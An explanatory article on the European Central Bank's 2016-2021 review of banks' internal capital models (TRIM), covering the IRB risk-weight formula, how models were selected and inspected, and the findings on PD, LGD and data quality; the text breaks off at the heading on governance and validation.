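# The ECB's Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM), 2016 to 2021

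## What bank internal models are and why the ECB reviewed them

From 2016 to 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB) examined the statistical models that large euro-area banks use to calculate their own capital requirements, in a project called the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM). According to the project's final report, *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies. The ECB estimated that the resulting measures raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion.

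Capital here means the money that shareholders have put into a bank or left in it. It absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. To decide how much capital a bank needs, regulators multiply each of its exposures by a weight that reflects its risk, then add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA). The CET1 ratio is the bank's highest-quality capital, Common Equity Tier 1, divided by RWA. A bank with €10 billion of CET1 capital and €100 billion of RWA has a ratio of 10%. If its risk weights fall by a fifth, RWA drop to €80 billion and the ratio rises to 12.5%, even though the bank's loans and capital have not changed.

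Banks get their risk weights for loans in one of two ways. Under the standardised approach, regulation fixes the weight, for instance 100% for an unsecured loan to a company without an external credit rating. With its supervisor's permission, a bank can instead use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which it estimates the risk of its borrowers with its own models and puts the estimates into a formula that regulation prescribes. Both approaches come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors from the main financial centres agree standards that the EU then turns into law. The Committee calls minimum requirements "Pillar 1", so the ECB calls the models in TRIM "Pillar 1 internal models".

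### From a borrower's risk to a risk weight

The IRB formula takes four inputs. The probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that the borrower defaults within one year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the exposure that the bank loses if that happens. The other two are the amount outstanding at default and the loan's maturity in years (M). Banks using the foundation version of the approach estimate only the PD and use standard values set by regulation for the rest, while banks using the advanced version estimate all four.

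While TRIM ran, Article 153 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), known as the Capital Requirements Regulation, gave the risk weight (RW) of a corporate loan not in default as:

RW = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b) × 12.5 × 1.06

N is the cumulative standard normal distribution and G its inverse. The remaining two terms depend only on the PD:

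R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the reasoning behind each part of the formula. A bank's PD estimates the chance of default in an average year. The N term converts it into the default rate for a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. R, the asset correlation, measures how closely a borrower's fortunes follow the general economy. It runs from 24% for the safest firms down to 12% for the riskiest, on the view that weak firms tend to fail for reasons of their own. Firms with annual sales below €50 million get a lower R, and large financial companies get a higher one. Multiplying the bad-year default rate by LGD gives the loss in that year. The formula then subtracts the expected loss, PD × LGD, which banks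 should cover through provisions and the interest they charge.

The maturity term adds capital for longer loans because the borrower's credit quality has more time to deteriorate. The factor 12.5 is the reciprocal of the 8% minimum capital ratio and converts a capital requirement into a risk weight. The 1.06 is a scaling factor, which the Basel Committee provided for in Basel II to keep total minimum capital broadly unchanged while still giving banks a reason to adopt the more advanced methods.

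The Committee treated LGD differently from PD. It considered a similar function for converting average LGD into downturn LGD, but decided that banks' practices were still too unsettled for a single function and left banks using the advanced approach to estimate downturn LGD themselves.

For a €1 million loan to a large company with a PD of 1%, an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, R is 19.3% and the stressed default rate is 14.0%. The loss in the bad year is 14.0% × 45%, or 6.3% of the loan, and subtracting the expected loss of 0.45% leaves about 5.9%. The maturity term multiplies this by 1.26, which gives a capital requirement of 7.4%. Multiplying that by 12.5 gives a risk weight of 92%, which the 1.06 factor raises to 98%. The table shows the effect of changing one input while holding the others constant.

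| Loan of €1 million | Weight before the 1.06 factor | Weight with it | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD 1%, LGD 45%, 2.5 years | 92% | 98% | €78,000 |
| LGD 30% instead | 62% | 65% | €52,000 |
| PD 0.5% instead | 70% | 74% | €59,000 |
| Maturity 5 years instead | 124% | 131% | €105,000 |

The capital requirement is proportional to LGD, but halving the PD reduces it by only about a quarter. In the foundation version, regulation prescribes an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years for an ordinary unsecured loan. A bank that has permission to use its own LGD estimate and sets it at 30% therefore needs a third less capital for the same loan.

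TRIM also covered two kinds of model for risks outside the loan book. Market-risk models estimate how much a bank could lose on its trading positions when prices move. Their main measure is value-at-risk (VaR), here the trading loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of days if the model is right. Counterparty credit risk models apply to derivatives and similar contracts. The amount a counterparty would owe the bank if it defaulted next year depends on market prices at that time, so the model must also simulate the size of the exposure.

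### Evidence of differences unrelated to risk

Two banks can report very different average risk weights because one lends against family homes and the other to property developers. IRB is meant to capture that difference. After the financial crisis of 2007-09, regulators and outside critics came to suspect that much of the variation came instead from how banks defined their data, which modelling choices they made and what their national supervisors allowed. The ECB calls this non-risk-based, or unwarranted, variability. It is hard to measure because outsiders can see a bank's average risk weight but not how risky its loans really are.

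The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules, tried to narrow down the causes of the differences between banks by adjusting for one factor after another. EBA (2013) used supervisory data for 89 banks in 16 countries as of December 2011. Credit risk made up about 77% of their risk-weighted assets (RWA). For each bank, the agency calculated a "global charge", which is credit RWA plus 12.5 times expected loss, divided by exposure. The charge differed by 70 percentage points between the 5th and 95th percentiles of banks. Adjusting for the share of each bank's book under the standardised approach widened the gap to 75.4 points. Adjusting next for differences in the standardised weights reduced it to 61.8 points, then adjusting for the mix of internal ratings-based (IRB) portfolios reduced it to 46.9, and adjusting for the share of loans already in default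 reduced it to 29.1.

So the structure of balance sheets explained more than half of the spread. The remaining 29 points are not a measure of error, because some banks pick safer companies or take better collateral within the same category of loan, and the EBA could not separate this from differences in modelling with aggregate data. It also cautioned that some of the factors it had attributed to balance sheet structure, such as the treatment of defaulted loans, might also reflect differing practices.

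A cleaner method is to have many banks assess the same borrowers. The Basel Committee started with trading books in its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) and did the same for loans later that year. Its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) combined supervisory data on more than 100 banks with a benchmarking exercise in which 32 large international banks assessed sovereign, bank and corporate exposures. Here too, most of the variation in the wider sample came from the composition of assets. In the benchmarking exercise, the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed on the levels of both PD and LGD. For some outliers, this could move a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though most banks fell within a narrower range.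 Most of the borrowers were of a kind that seldom defaults, and with so few defaults to learn from, even careful banks would be expected to disagree somewhat.

Checking whether banks' estimates are accurate requires comparing them with actual outcomes, not just with other banks' estimates. The Basel Committee (2016) did this in a second report, published when TRIM had just begun. Averaged across banks, PDs were reasonably in line with actual default rates, but the match was weaker for LGD and other parameters. Estimates differed from outcomes much more at individual banks than on average, partly because retail lending depends on local conditions. Some estimates lacked empirical support.

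None of this shows whether banks erred by accident or to their own advantage. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) examined that question in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 adopted IRB after Basel II was introduced in 2007, and they moved their portfolios to it in stages, as supervisors approved each model. For some years, therefore, these banks reported PDs both for loans where the PD determined the capital requirement and for loans where it did not. Many firms also borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan already under IRB and the other still under the standardised approach. A PD applies to the firm rather than the loan, so both banks were estimating the same number.

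For the same firm in the same year, PDs were 22 to 29% lower when banks used them to calculate capital requirements. Correcting a gap of that size at the median PD would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%. The average PD on IRB loans was also below the actual default rate in every year from 2008 to 2012, in both recession and recovery, while the same banks' PDs on their other loans roughly matched or exceeded the default rate. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of the banks' IRB loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Most of that increase comes from the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, where banks reported an average PD of 0.06% and 0.53% of borrowers defaulted. The €34.7 billion figure is rough and uses five years that included a deep recession as its benchmark, weaknesses that the comparison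 of two banks lending to the same firm does not share.

The evidence on whether banks understated PDs deliberately is mixed. The shortfall was largest where it saved the most capital. It was greater for low-PD firms, whose risk weights are most sensitive to small changes in PD, and at thinly capitalised banks. Interest rates were higher on the IRB loans, which suggests that loan officers knew about risk that the PDs left out, although the researchers could only estimate these rates, and only for a small part of the sample. But PDs on existing loans did not drop when a portfolio moved to IRB. The gap appeared in new lending, so it could have arisen without any intent to understate risk, because the bank whose model happens to be most optimistic about a firm offers the best terms and wins the loan. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they point out that the bank ends up with too little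 capital either way.

### Whether to keep the models

The case for internal models starts with the flaws in the earlier rules. The first Basel agreement of 1988 sorted loans into a few broad categories, each with a single weight. Within a category, a riskier loan earned more interest but needed no more capital, so banks had an incentive to make riskier loans. Standardised weights still have some of this defect. When the Basel Committee proposed to restrict models, the Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, objected that a handful of standard categories overstates the risk of the best borrowers and understates that of the weakest (IIF 2016). The IIF is an interested party, but its argument is sound as far as it goes, and the evidence gives it some support. The banks in the 2013 exercise ranked borrowers in much the same order. In the German data, the models under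 IRB were slightly better at telling future defaulters from other borrowers than the models still awaiting approval.

The case against internal models rests on incentives and the difficulty of enforcement. A bank that estimates its own risk gains from a low estimate. Many banks run more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and a supervisor who examines them one at a time has few defaults to use as evidence that any one model is wrong. Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler rules with less discretion could work better. They doubt that handing the modelling to supervisors would help much, because banks would adapt their lending to whatever the official model missed. They also found that the reform harmed competition, because only large banks could afford IRB, and these banks then expanded lending by about 9% relative to the rest.

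Together, the studies show that the models rank borrowers well but are much less reliable in estimating the level of risk, on which capital depends. LGD estimates look weaker than PD estimates. These findings support checking how banks calibrate their models and overriding the results where data are scarce, but they do not support a return to flat weights everywhere. In its final Basel III reforms of December 2017, the Basel Committee restricted models in some areas and kept them in others.

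### The ECB inherits the models

Even well-calibrated models give results that cannot be compared across countries if supervisors interpret the same rule differently. Banks complained about this too. In a response to the Basel Committee, BNP Paribas (2013) listed differences in supervisory practice among the main sources of unequal competition.

The ECB became responsible for this problem in the euro area in November 2014, when it took over direct supervision of the largest banks, which it calls significant institutions. Until then, each country's supervisor, or national competent authority, had approved and overseen its banks' models. The ECB inherited those approvals and the national practices behind them. Its project report attributes some of the deficiencies TRIM later found to "historic deviations in how requirements have been understood at national level", and others to rules that had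 never been clear. A bank could therefore fail to meet a requirement as the ECB interpreted it, even after years of satisfying its national supervisor.

The ECB launched TRIM with the national authorities at the start of 2016. According to the project report, it had two aims: to confirm that the models complied with the law and were adequate for their purpose, and to supervise models uniformly across the euro area. TRIM dealt with how banks and supervisors applied existing rules, while the Basel Committee, the EBA and EU legislators were responsible for rewriting them.

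It is less clear whether reducing unwarranted variability was also a main aim. The project report states that TRIM contributed to this reduction within its mandate, whereas the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models* lists it as a main goal. The ECB took no side in the larger dispute, stating in the same FAQ that it "did not intend to persuade or dissuade banks from using internal models".

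## How the ECB chose the models and inspected them

A thorough inspection takes a team months, so the ECB could not examine every model. It chose the most important ones and called the review "targeted".

The ECB first settled the list of banks. According to its project report, TRIM in principle covered every significant institution that had an approved model for the relevant risks when the project started. The ECB dropped banks that were merging or about to leave its direct supervision, and added some that received their first model approval during the project. The final list had 65 banks, including 14 in Germany, eight in France, seven in Italy and six in Spain. At the end of 2019, the 65 banks held more than 85% of the assets of all significant institutions.

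### Choosing the models

The ECB left out models of operational risk, the risk of loss from failures of processes, people or systems. The Basel Committee intended to end the use of these models, so inspecting them would have taken up scarce staff time for little lasting benefit. For the same reason, the ECB left out models of credit valuation adjustment risk, the risk that derivatives lose value because a counterparty becomes less creditworthy. It also left out models for correlation trading, a specialised business in credit derivatives.

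With those exceptions, the ECB could inspect every approved market-risk model, at 31 banks, and every approved counterparty-risk model, at eight. There were far too many credit-risk models to inspect them all, so a group of experts from the ECB and the national authorities ranked them by materiality and criticality. Materiality meant the amount of lending a model covered. Criticality meant how well the model seemed to perform, judging by the bank's own validation and audit work, the EBA's regular comparison of banks' model results, and supervisors' opinions. The group surveyed supervisors and sent the banks a questionnaire about their models. It also looked at the results of earlier inspections and the model changes banks were planning.

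The credit models the ECB selected covered 66% of the in-scope exposure. The in-scope exposure excludes all lending under the standardised approach, loans to central governments and central banks, equity holdings, and specialised lending for which the bank only assigns each loan to a supervisory category.

The ECB designed the sample to be representative of approved models in general, but its selection criteria may have skewed it. Choosing models because they seemed to perform badly should turn up more deficiencies than a random draw would. Choosing the largest models may have the opposite effect, since banks probably take the most care over those. The sample covered two-thirds of the exposure, which limits how misleading it can be about lending as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about the many small models that no team inspected.

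Banks need permission to make a material change to a model. Where a bank had asked for such a change, the ECB tried to have one team assess the request and carry out the TRIM inspection at the same time. It did so in 81 of the 200 investigations. The ECB's estimate of TRIM's effect on RWA therefore includes the effect of changes that the banks had requested.

| Models inspected | Investigations | Of which merged with a bank's request | ECB and national staff per team | Outside staff per team |
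|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: retail and small-business loans | 85 | 36 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Credit: low-default portfolios | 76 | 24 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Market risk | 31 | 13 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Counterparty credit risk | 8 | 8 | 7.6 | 0.8 |

Low-default portfolios were mainly loans to medium-sized and large companies and to financial institutions, plus specialised lending. The ECB split credit risk models into two groups to make the work manageable. It never formally defined the boundary between them, so a few models were placed in one group despite having the characteristics of the other.

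### The timetable

Preparation ran from January 2016 to the first quarter of 2017. The ECB set up a steering body, the Harmonisation Board, with senior model experts and managers from its own staff and the national authorities. Six expert groups, called centres of competence, worked under it. One selected the credit models. The others decided which modelling topics were most likely to cause unwarranted variability, wrote the inspection methods for those topics, and later advised the inspection teams and compared their results.

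On-site work began in the second quarter of 2017. Until mid-2018, the teams mostly inspected models for retail and small-business loans, market risk and counterparty risk. They then turned to low-default portfolios until the end of 2019. In its annual report on supervision in 2017, the ECB reported 92 TRIM investigations launched that year, in addition to 70 other model investigations, 37 of them on site. The ECB's *Update on the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM)* (2019), a letter to the banks' boards dated 21 November, announced that the on-site phase was over for all 200 investigations.

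The paperwork took longer. The annual report for 2017 forecast that the project would finish in 2019, but by April 2019 the expected date was early 2020, according to a law firm's client note on Mondaq (2019). In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the ECB postponed decisions that it had not yet sent to banks by six months. It resumed the process in October and closed TRIM in April 2021 by publishing the project report.

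### One investigation from start to finish

An investigation began when the ECB appointed a head of mission, put together a team and agreed the scope and timetable. It then sent the bank a notification letter and a request for data. The data requests followed a standard form so that teams at different banks could run the same tests, and several heads of mission later called them key to working efficiently. Before going on site, the team collected documents on how the bank had developed, implemented and validated the model, and checked that the data were adequate for testing.

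The on-site phase opened with a kick-off meeting and lasted about 14 weeks on average. The team read the documents, analysed the data and interviewed the bank's staff, who also walked it through their processes. For each topic, it had to apply the common "inspection techniques and tools", methods and checks that the centres of competence had prepared for each type of risk. It held regular calls with those centres and with the project office. By the end of the phase, the team had drafted an assessment report that listed the deficiencies it had recorded, known as findings, and graded the severity of each.

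An expert from the ECB, or from a national authority other than the one leading the investigation, then checked the draft to make sure that the team had followed the method and that similar shortcomings at different banks led to similar findings and grades. For credit risk, a second expert later repeated the comparison across banks, which produced additional findings in several cases. The bank heard the results at a one-day exit meeting and could comment in writing on the facts and the findings. The head of mission then completed the report, which went to the bank and to the ECB division that drafted the supervisory decision. The process took about 30 weeks on average from kick-off to final report, with more than half of that time coming after the on-site work had ended.

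As a last check, each centre of competence compared the finished reports on its type of risk to see how banks built their models, which weaknesses recurred, and whether teams had treated the same weakness differently. The ECB calls this horizontal analysis. If it produced new findings too late for a bank's first decision, the ECB could issue a second one. The need to compare reports also delayed the first decisions. Danièle Nouy, then chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, explained in a letter to a member of the European Parliament that the ECB waited until 2018 to follow up on the on-site investigations because it first wanted a representative sample of finished reports (Nouy (2018)).

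TRIM was supposed to even out national differences in supervision, but according to the ECB's FAQ, national authorities staffed most of the investigations, and those authorities had originally approved many of the models. The ECB did send some teams whose head came from neither the bank's home country nor a host country. But Nouy described 2018 as a pilot year for increasing the number of such missions across on-site supervision, and by then 92 TRIM investigations had already started. Keeping standards equal therefore depended largely on the cross-country check of each report. A reviewer who works from a draft report and talks to the head of mission can see that a grade is too lenient, but will have more trouble noticing a problem that the team never wrote down.

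### The review of governance

Some legal requirements apply to a bank as a whole rather than to any one model. The bank must have people who test its models independently, an audit function that reviews them, and managers who understand what they approve. The ECB reviewed these "general topics" separately between 2016 and 2017, using a questionnaire, the bank's documents and a short visit instead of a full inspection.

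The review covered eight areas:

- overarching principles, such as how the bank manages the risk that a model is wrong
- the roll-out of the IRB approach across the bank's portfolios, and its permanent use of the standardised approach for some of them
- internal governance
- internal validation
- internal audit
- the use of the models in the bank's own decisions
- the management of model changes
- the involvement of third parties

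All but the first applied only to credit-risk models. For market and counterparty risk, the on-site teams examined the most relevant of these areas themselves. The ECB compared answers from 55 banks. It left out banks already undergoing an inspection of model governance and those whose first TRIM investigation was due in the second part of the project, when the on-site team would examine the same areas.

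The ECB used the lighter method because it judged that governance affects differences in RWA less than modelling choices do, though it concedes that it cannot demonstrate this. The judgement is plausible for any single year, since the risk-weight formula uses a bank's PD but not its validation policy. It is less secure over a longer period, because weak validation can let a poor PD estimate go uncorrected.

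### Inspectors and consultants

EU rules required someone from the ECB or a national authority to lead every team, and on average these authorities supplied at least half of each team. Outside staff, mostly consultants, made up a little over a third, based on the averages in the table weighted by the number of investigations. Their share was highest for retail and small-business loans. Reviews of IT and data quality, and of how banks assigned ratings, generally relied more on outsiders than on supervisors.

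Before TRIM started, the ECB already had too few model inspectors to handle banks' routine requests to approve new models and model changes, and those requests continued during the project. It hired and redeployed staff, but considered consultants necessary to finish on time. Outside support for TRIM cost €45.1 million in 2017, which was €10.9 million less than budgeted and about 10% of all ECB spending on supervision that year. According to the ECB's annual report on supervision, this support cost €45.7 million in 2018, or 60% of what the ECB spent on consultants for supervisory work.

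Banks paid for this through the ECB's supervisory fees. The ECB (2017) put the year's fees at €425 million and attributed most of a 10% rise in costs to TRIM. GlobalCapital's *TRIM*, a comment piece from February 2017, referred to "a small army of consultants" and put the cost of the exercise at 15% of that year's supervision budget. The ECB had budgeted about 12% of planned spending for the outside support, so the 15% may include the cost of the ECB's own staff.

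GlobalCapital did not allege any conflict of interest, but there was a risk of one because consulting firms also advise banks on their models. A firm that helped find faults in a bank's model could later sell the bank the work of fixing them. The ECB's hiring criteria made some overlap between the two kinds of work likely. In *Provision of services with regard to On–Site Supervisory Activities* (2017), a tender notice for on-site supervision in general, the ECB asked for firms that had already reviewed whether significant institutions complied with banking regulation and had assessed risk models.

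The ECB wrote several safeguards against conflicts of interest into its contracts for TRIM. Firms had to keep their TRIM teams strictly separate from the rest of their business. A cooling-off period barred the firm, and specifically the members of the project team, from related work immediately afterwards. Before assigning a firm to an investigation, the ECB asked it about conflicting engagements, and some firms sought permission in advance for work that might look like a conflict. These rules are sensible but depend heavily on what the firms disclose about themselves.

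The ECB later moved to rely less on consultants. In July 2019, it told members of the European Parliament, who had asked about a case unrelated to TRIM, that it was building up its own experts, mainly for stress tests. It said these experts could work on model investigations between stress tests, which would also reduce its spending on consultants for those investigations.

### The guide to internal models

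The inspectors needed a common reading of the law to apply it evenly, so the ECB set one out in a guide. It published the first version for industry comment on 28 February 2017. The guide explains how the ECB understands the existing legal requirements but cannot add to or change them. It concentrates on topics where banks' practices differed most.

One such topic is how a bank should treat defaulted loans from which it is still recovering money. Suppose a bank has recovered €40 on a defaulted loan of €100 and expects another €30 from selling a repossessed flat. Ignoring discounting and costs, the loss is 60% if the bank counts only the money received so far and 30% if it includes the expected sale. If it leaves the loan out of its data, the loan has no effect on its LGD. The ECB found banks using all three treatments, and the guide explains how they should analyse unfinished recoveries,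 including collateral that they have repossessed but not yet sold. Banks also differed in how much default history they used to estimate a PD. Some used only five years, while others used everything they had without considering whether the period was representative.

After the first round of comments, the ECB opened a formal consultation on a revised text in 2018. The consultation process drew 1,103 responses. Credit risk drew the most comments (414), including 127 on LGD. The ECB published the final chapter on general topics in November 2018 and the chapters on the three types of risk in July 2019, then combined them in October 2019.

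By then the on-site work was almost over, so most teams had inspected banks against an interpretation that was still under discussion. The ECB maintained that its decisions enforced only the law in force, and it used non-binding recommendations to point banks towards future requirements. The distinction between current and future requirements was not always clear, because the guide referred to EBA standards and guidelines, some of which were not yet binding. The ECB defended this by saying that the passages it cited were an appropriate reading of the existing regulation. It also used some of the second decisions to take account of the updated guide.

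The ECB continued to revise the guide after TRIM ended, issuing new versions in February 2024 and on 28 July 2025. The July 2025 version is the latest listed by the consultancy Management Solutions (2026). It mainly brings the guide into line with the EU law that implements the final Basel III reforms. According to the ECB (2025), the credit-risk chapter has updated expectations on the definition of default, on estimating PD and LGD, and on validation and audit. Market risk now has two chapters, one for the old rules and one for the new, because the European Commission had delayed the new rules.

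The revision also added a section on machine learning, after banks asked for clarification. The ECB expects models that use these techniques to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The guide still applies to a large part of bank capital. In June 2024, the banks the ECB supervises directly used internal models to calculate about 60% of their credit RWA.

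## What the inspectors found

The ECB recorded more than 5,800 findings in TRIM. It graded each one from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact), and about 30% fell into the top two grades, which count as high severity. The grade reflects the actual or potential effect on a bank's capital, governance and risk control, so a high-severity finding does not always mean that the bank held too little capital.

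| Area | Findings | Average per investigation | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: retail and small-business loans | 2,000 | 24 | 30% |
| Credit: low-default portfolios | about 1,700 | 22 | 38% |
| Data quality: retail and small-business loans | 445 | 5 | 23% |
| Data quality: low-default portfolios | 321 | 4 | 38% |
| Market risk | over 900 | 29 | 26% |
| Counterparty credit risk | 236 | 29 | 23% |

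Some findings stemmed from national readings of the rules or from unclear requirements. Most countries, for example, had never specified how many years of defaults a bank should use to estimate a PD, so banks there generally used whatever data they had. Findings that concerned no binding rule, such as those that referred only to draft standards, made up about 7% of the findings on retail and small-business models and 2.4% of those on low-default models.

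The counts also depend on how each team grouped shortcomings into findings. The 445 data-quality findings in the table covered 505 shortcomings. The share of investigations with a severe fault on a topic is a better guide to how widespread a problem was.

### Probability of default

To estimate PDs, a bank scores its borrowers and usually sorts them into grades. It then works out what share of borrowers defaulted in each year and averages those rates over a long period. Finally, it has to add a margin of conservatism to allow for weaknesses in its data and method.

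The averaging step is simple, but several banks got it wrong. The ECB illustrates the error with a hypothetical portfolio that grows while its default rate falls:

| Year | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 30 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1,500 | 40 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1,800 | 45 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 2,100 | 50 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 2,400 | 55 | 2.3% |

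The correct long-run average is the mean of the seven yearly rates, 3.1%. The banks instead pooled the years, dividing all 280 defaults by the sum of the yearly borrower numbers, 10,300. This gives 2.7%, because pooling gives more weight to the later years, which had more borrowers and the lowest default rates. The resulting PD is about 11.5% too low. For a corporate loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the error lowers the risk weight from 137% to 132%. Pooling would raise the PD if a portfolio grew during a downturn, but banks tend to expand in good years.

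Some banks also counted customers who had no loan or credit line at the start of the one-year period over which defaults were measured. These customers are often less likely to default, so including them lowers the default rate.

The choice of years can matter more than the calculation. In another of the ECB's examples, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005-17 but only 0.8% over 2013-17, a period that leaves out the financial crisis. Using the lower figure would cut the capital requirement for the same corporate loan by about a fifth. Most of the retail and small-business models included at least part of the crisis, with 90% using data from 2009 and 70% using data from 2008. But only 29% had at least ten years of data, and inspectors found that in around 40% of the models the bank had chosen an unsuitable period or had not justified its choice.

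The most common findings on PD models concerned how well they separated safer borrowers from riskier ones. In more than half of the retail and small-business models, the scores separated borrowers poorly or the grades grouped them badly. If one grade mixes borrowers of very different risk, a bank can replace the safer ones with riskier ones without any immediate rise in its capital requirement. These findings qualify the earlier evidence that internal models rank borrowers well. That evidence came from loans to companies, banks and governments, while these models mainly covered households and small firms. A model can also rank borrowers broadly correctly but use grades that are too coarse.

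Banks also differed in how quickly their grades responded to the economy. Some models moved borrowers between grades so readily that the portfolio's average PD followed each year's default rate, while others kept the average close to its long-run level. Two banks with identical loans could therefore report different RWA in the same year, even if both had calculated their default rates correctly. Many banks had paid little attention to this, and the ECB added an explanation to its guide.

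For probability of default (PD), more than 70% of the retail and small-business investigations produced no severe finding on the calculation of yearly default rates and their long-run average, and the ECB concluded that banks were generally capable of building adequate models.

### Loss given default

An LGD estimate starts from the losses on past defaults, known as realised LGD. For each defaulted loan, the bank adds up what it recovered, subtracts its costs and discounts the result to the date of default, since money that arrives years later is worth less.

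The discount rate alone can change the LGD. In the ECB's example, a borrower defaults owing €100, and the bank recovers €20 after two years, €10 after three and €5 after four. At a rate of 5.5%, these recoveries are worth €30.52 and the LGD is 69.5%. At 2%, they are worth €33.27 and the LGD is 66.7%. Because capital is proportional to LGD, the lower rate reduces the capital requirement by 4%. This is slightly more than the effect of the averaging error above, although that error changed the PD by 11.5%.

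The 5.5% discount rate follows EBA guidelines, which add five percentage points to a market interest rate, here 0.5%. Only 4% of the low-default models used a rate in line with the guidelines. Others used a fixed rate, the interest rate in the loan contract or no discounting. The guidelines did not become binding until 2022, so a different rate was not in itself a breach.

Inspectors found faults in how banks calculated realised LGD in every retail and small-business investigation that covered it. Korbinian Ibel, then a director general at the ECB, described some of them in a letter to banks (Ibel (2019), in *Interim update on the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM)*). Some banks left out part of their indirect costs or handled restructured loans badly. In about a third of cases, the bank could not connect a restructured loan to the one it replaced. The old loan can then look fully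 repaid when the bank has only swapped it for a new one.

Repeated defaults cause a similar problem. Suppose a borrower defaults, catches up on the payments and soon defaults again, and the bank then loses 40% of the loan. The average loss is 20% if the bank records two defaults, with losses of 0% and 40%, but 40% if it treats them as one. About a third of the retail and small-business models and 45% of the low-default models made no allowance for repeated defaults.

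All three treatments of unfinished recoveries described earlier were common. In 32% of the retail and small-business models, banks ignored these cases. In 21.5% they assumed that no more money would come in, and in 46.5% they estimated future recoveries. Ignoring the cases will often make LGD too low, because those that stay open longest tend to be the hardest to collect. Assuming no further recoveries will often make LGD too high, so some questionable practices raised the bank's capital requirements. Banks' estimates of future recoveries varied widely, from nearly full recovery to almost none.

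The law also requires an LGD suited to an economic downturn wherever that is higher than the long-run average. A bank can use the losses it observed in a bad period, or it can recalculate the LGD with, say, lower house prices. If it defines the bad period too broadly, it includes milder years, which lower the estimate. The ECB expected banks that made the same type of loan in the same country to choose similar periods, but the periods differed in timing and length. In 11% of the retail and small-business cases and 29% of the low-default cases, the bank made no downturn adjustment. Some of the banks in the low-default cases argued that all their data already came from a downturn. Wide variation is unsurprising because the Basel Committee had left the method to banks.

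Of the retail and small-business investigations that reviewed LGD, 95% produced at least one high-severity finding on it, compared with 67% for PD. In a 2019 newsletter, the ECB reported an average of 13 findings per investigation on LGD and seven on PD. Part of this gap may exist because the ECB divided LGD into nine topics and PD into six, which gave inspectors more places to record a finding on LGD. But the calculation of realised LGD alone led to a high-severity finding in 53% of investigations, and no PD topic exceeded 36%. These results support the earlier evidence that LGD estimates are weaker than PD estimates.

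### Portfolios with few defaults

Large companies and banks rarely default, which makes their PDs hard to estimate even with a sound method. If a bank lends to 500 companies that each have a true PD of 0.1%, it can expect about five defaults in ten years. One more or one fewer would change the estimated PD by a fifth.

Banks dealt with this shortage in several ways. About a quarter of the low-default models used "shadow ratings", meaning the bank built its model to reproduce outside agencies' ratings instead of predicting defaults directly. To set the level of the PDs, 31% of models relied only on the bank's own data and 29% only on external data. Others combined the two or pooled data with other banks, and the rest relied on expert judgement without any observed default rates.

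External data help only if the borrowers in them resemble the bank's own. The ECB found that in 57% of the cases where banks used external or pooled data, they had analysed this resemblance inadequately or not at all. Only half of the banks had checked whether the data's definition of default matched their own. Some models had not been recalibrated since the 2008-09 crisis.

Human judgement also played a larger part than in retail lending. Staff could override a model's rating, which is reasonable when they have relevant information that the model lacks. But 35% of banks had no dedicated framework for monitoring overrides, and 32% did not compare the model's performance before and after staff changed the ratings. Without that comparison, a bank cannot tell whether overrides improve the ratings or just make them more favourable.

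The LGD models had a more basic weakness. In 54% of the investigations that covered them, the estimates were not based on realised losses. Most of the banks concerned did calculate such losses, but only to check the estimates afterwards. The ECB expected 63% of these models to disappear under the final Basel III reforms, which no longer allow banks to model LGD for some of the portfolios they cover.

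In 96% of the low-default investigations, inspectors made at least one high-severity finding on PD or, where they reviewed it, LGD. Some of these findings reflect poor practice, such as the missing checks on external data. But better documentation and validation cannot make up for the shortage of defaults, so even a bank that corrected every fault would have uncertain estimates.

### Data quality

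A correct formula gives the wrong PD if the bank's records are wrong. If a computer system fails to flag one default in ten, the default rate comes out a tenth too low. According to Ibel, every bank investigated by then had findings on data quality.

The most common problems concerned how banks managed and checked their data. The ECB found such shortcomings in 92% of retail and small-business investigations and 85% of low-default investigations, and they were high severity in about 40% of each group. Many banks lacked adequate controls or suitable measures of data quality. In 59% of the retail and small-business investigations, the bank had allocated responsibility for data poorly, so nobody was clearly accountable for errors.

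Inspectors also found problems in banks' systems and data. In 62% of the retail and small-business investigations, they found faults in how the bank's systems applied the definition of default. In the low-default investigations, they found problems with IT infrastructure in 73% of cases and shortcomings in the technical tests in 72%, mostly errors in the historical data used to build the models. Banks with more centralised and automated systems had fewer technical shortcomings. This is consistent with errors arising when data pass through many separate systems, although banks that invest in their IT may also be more careful in other ways.

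### Governance and validation

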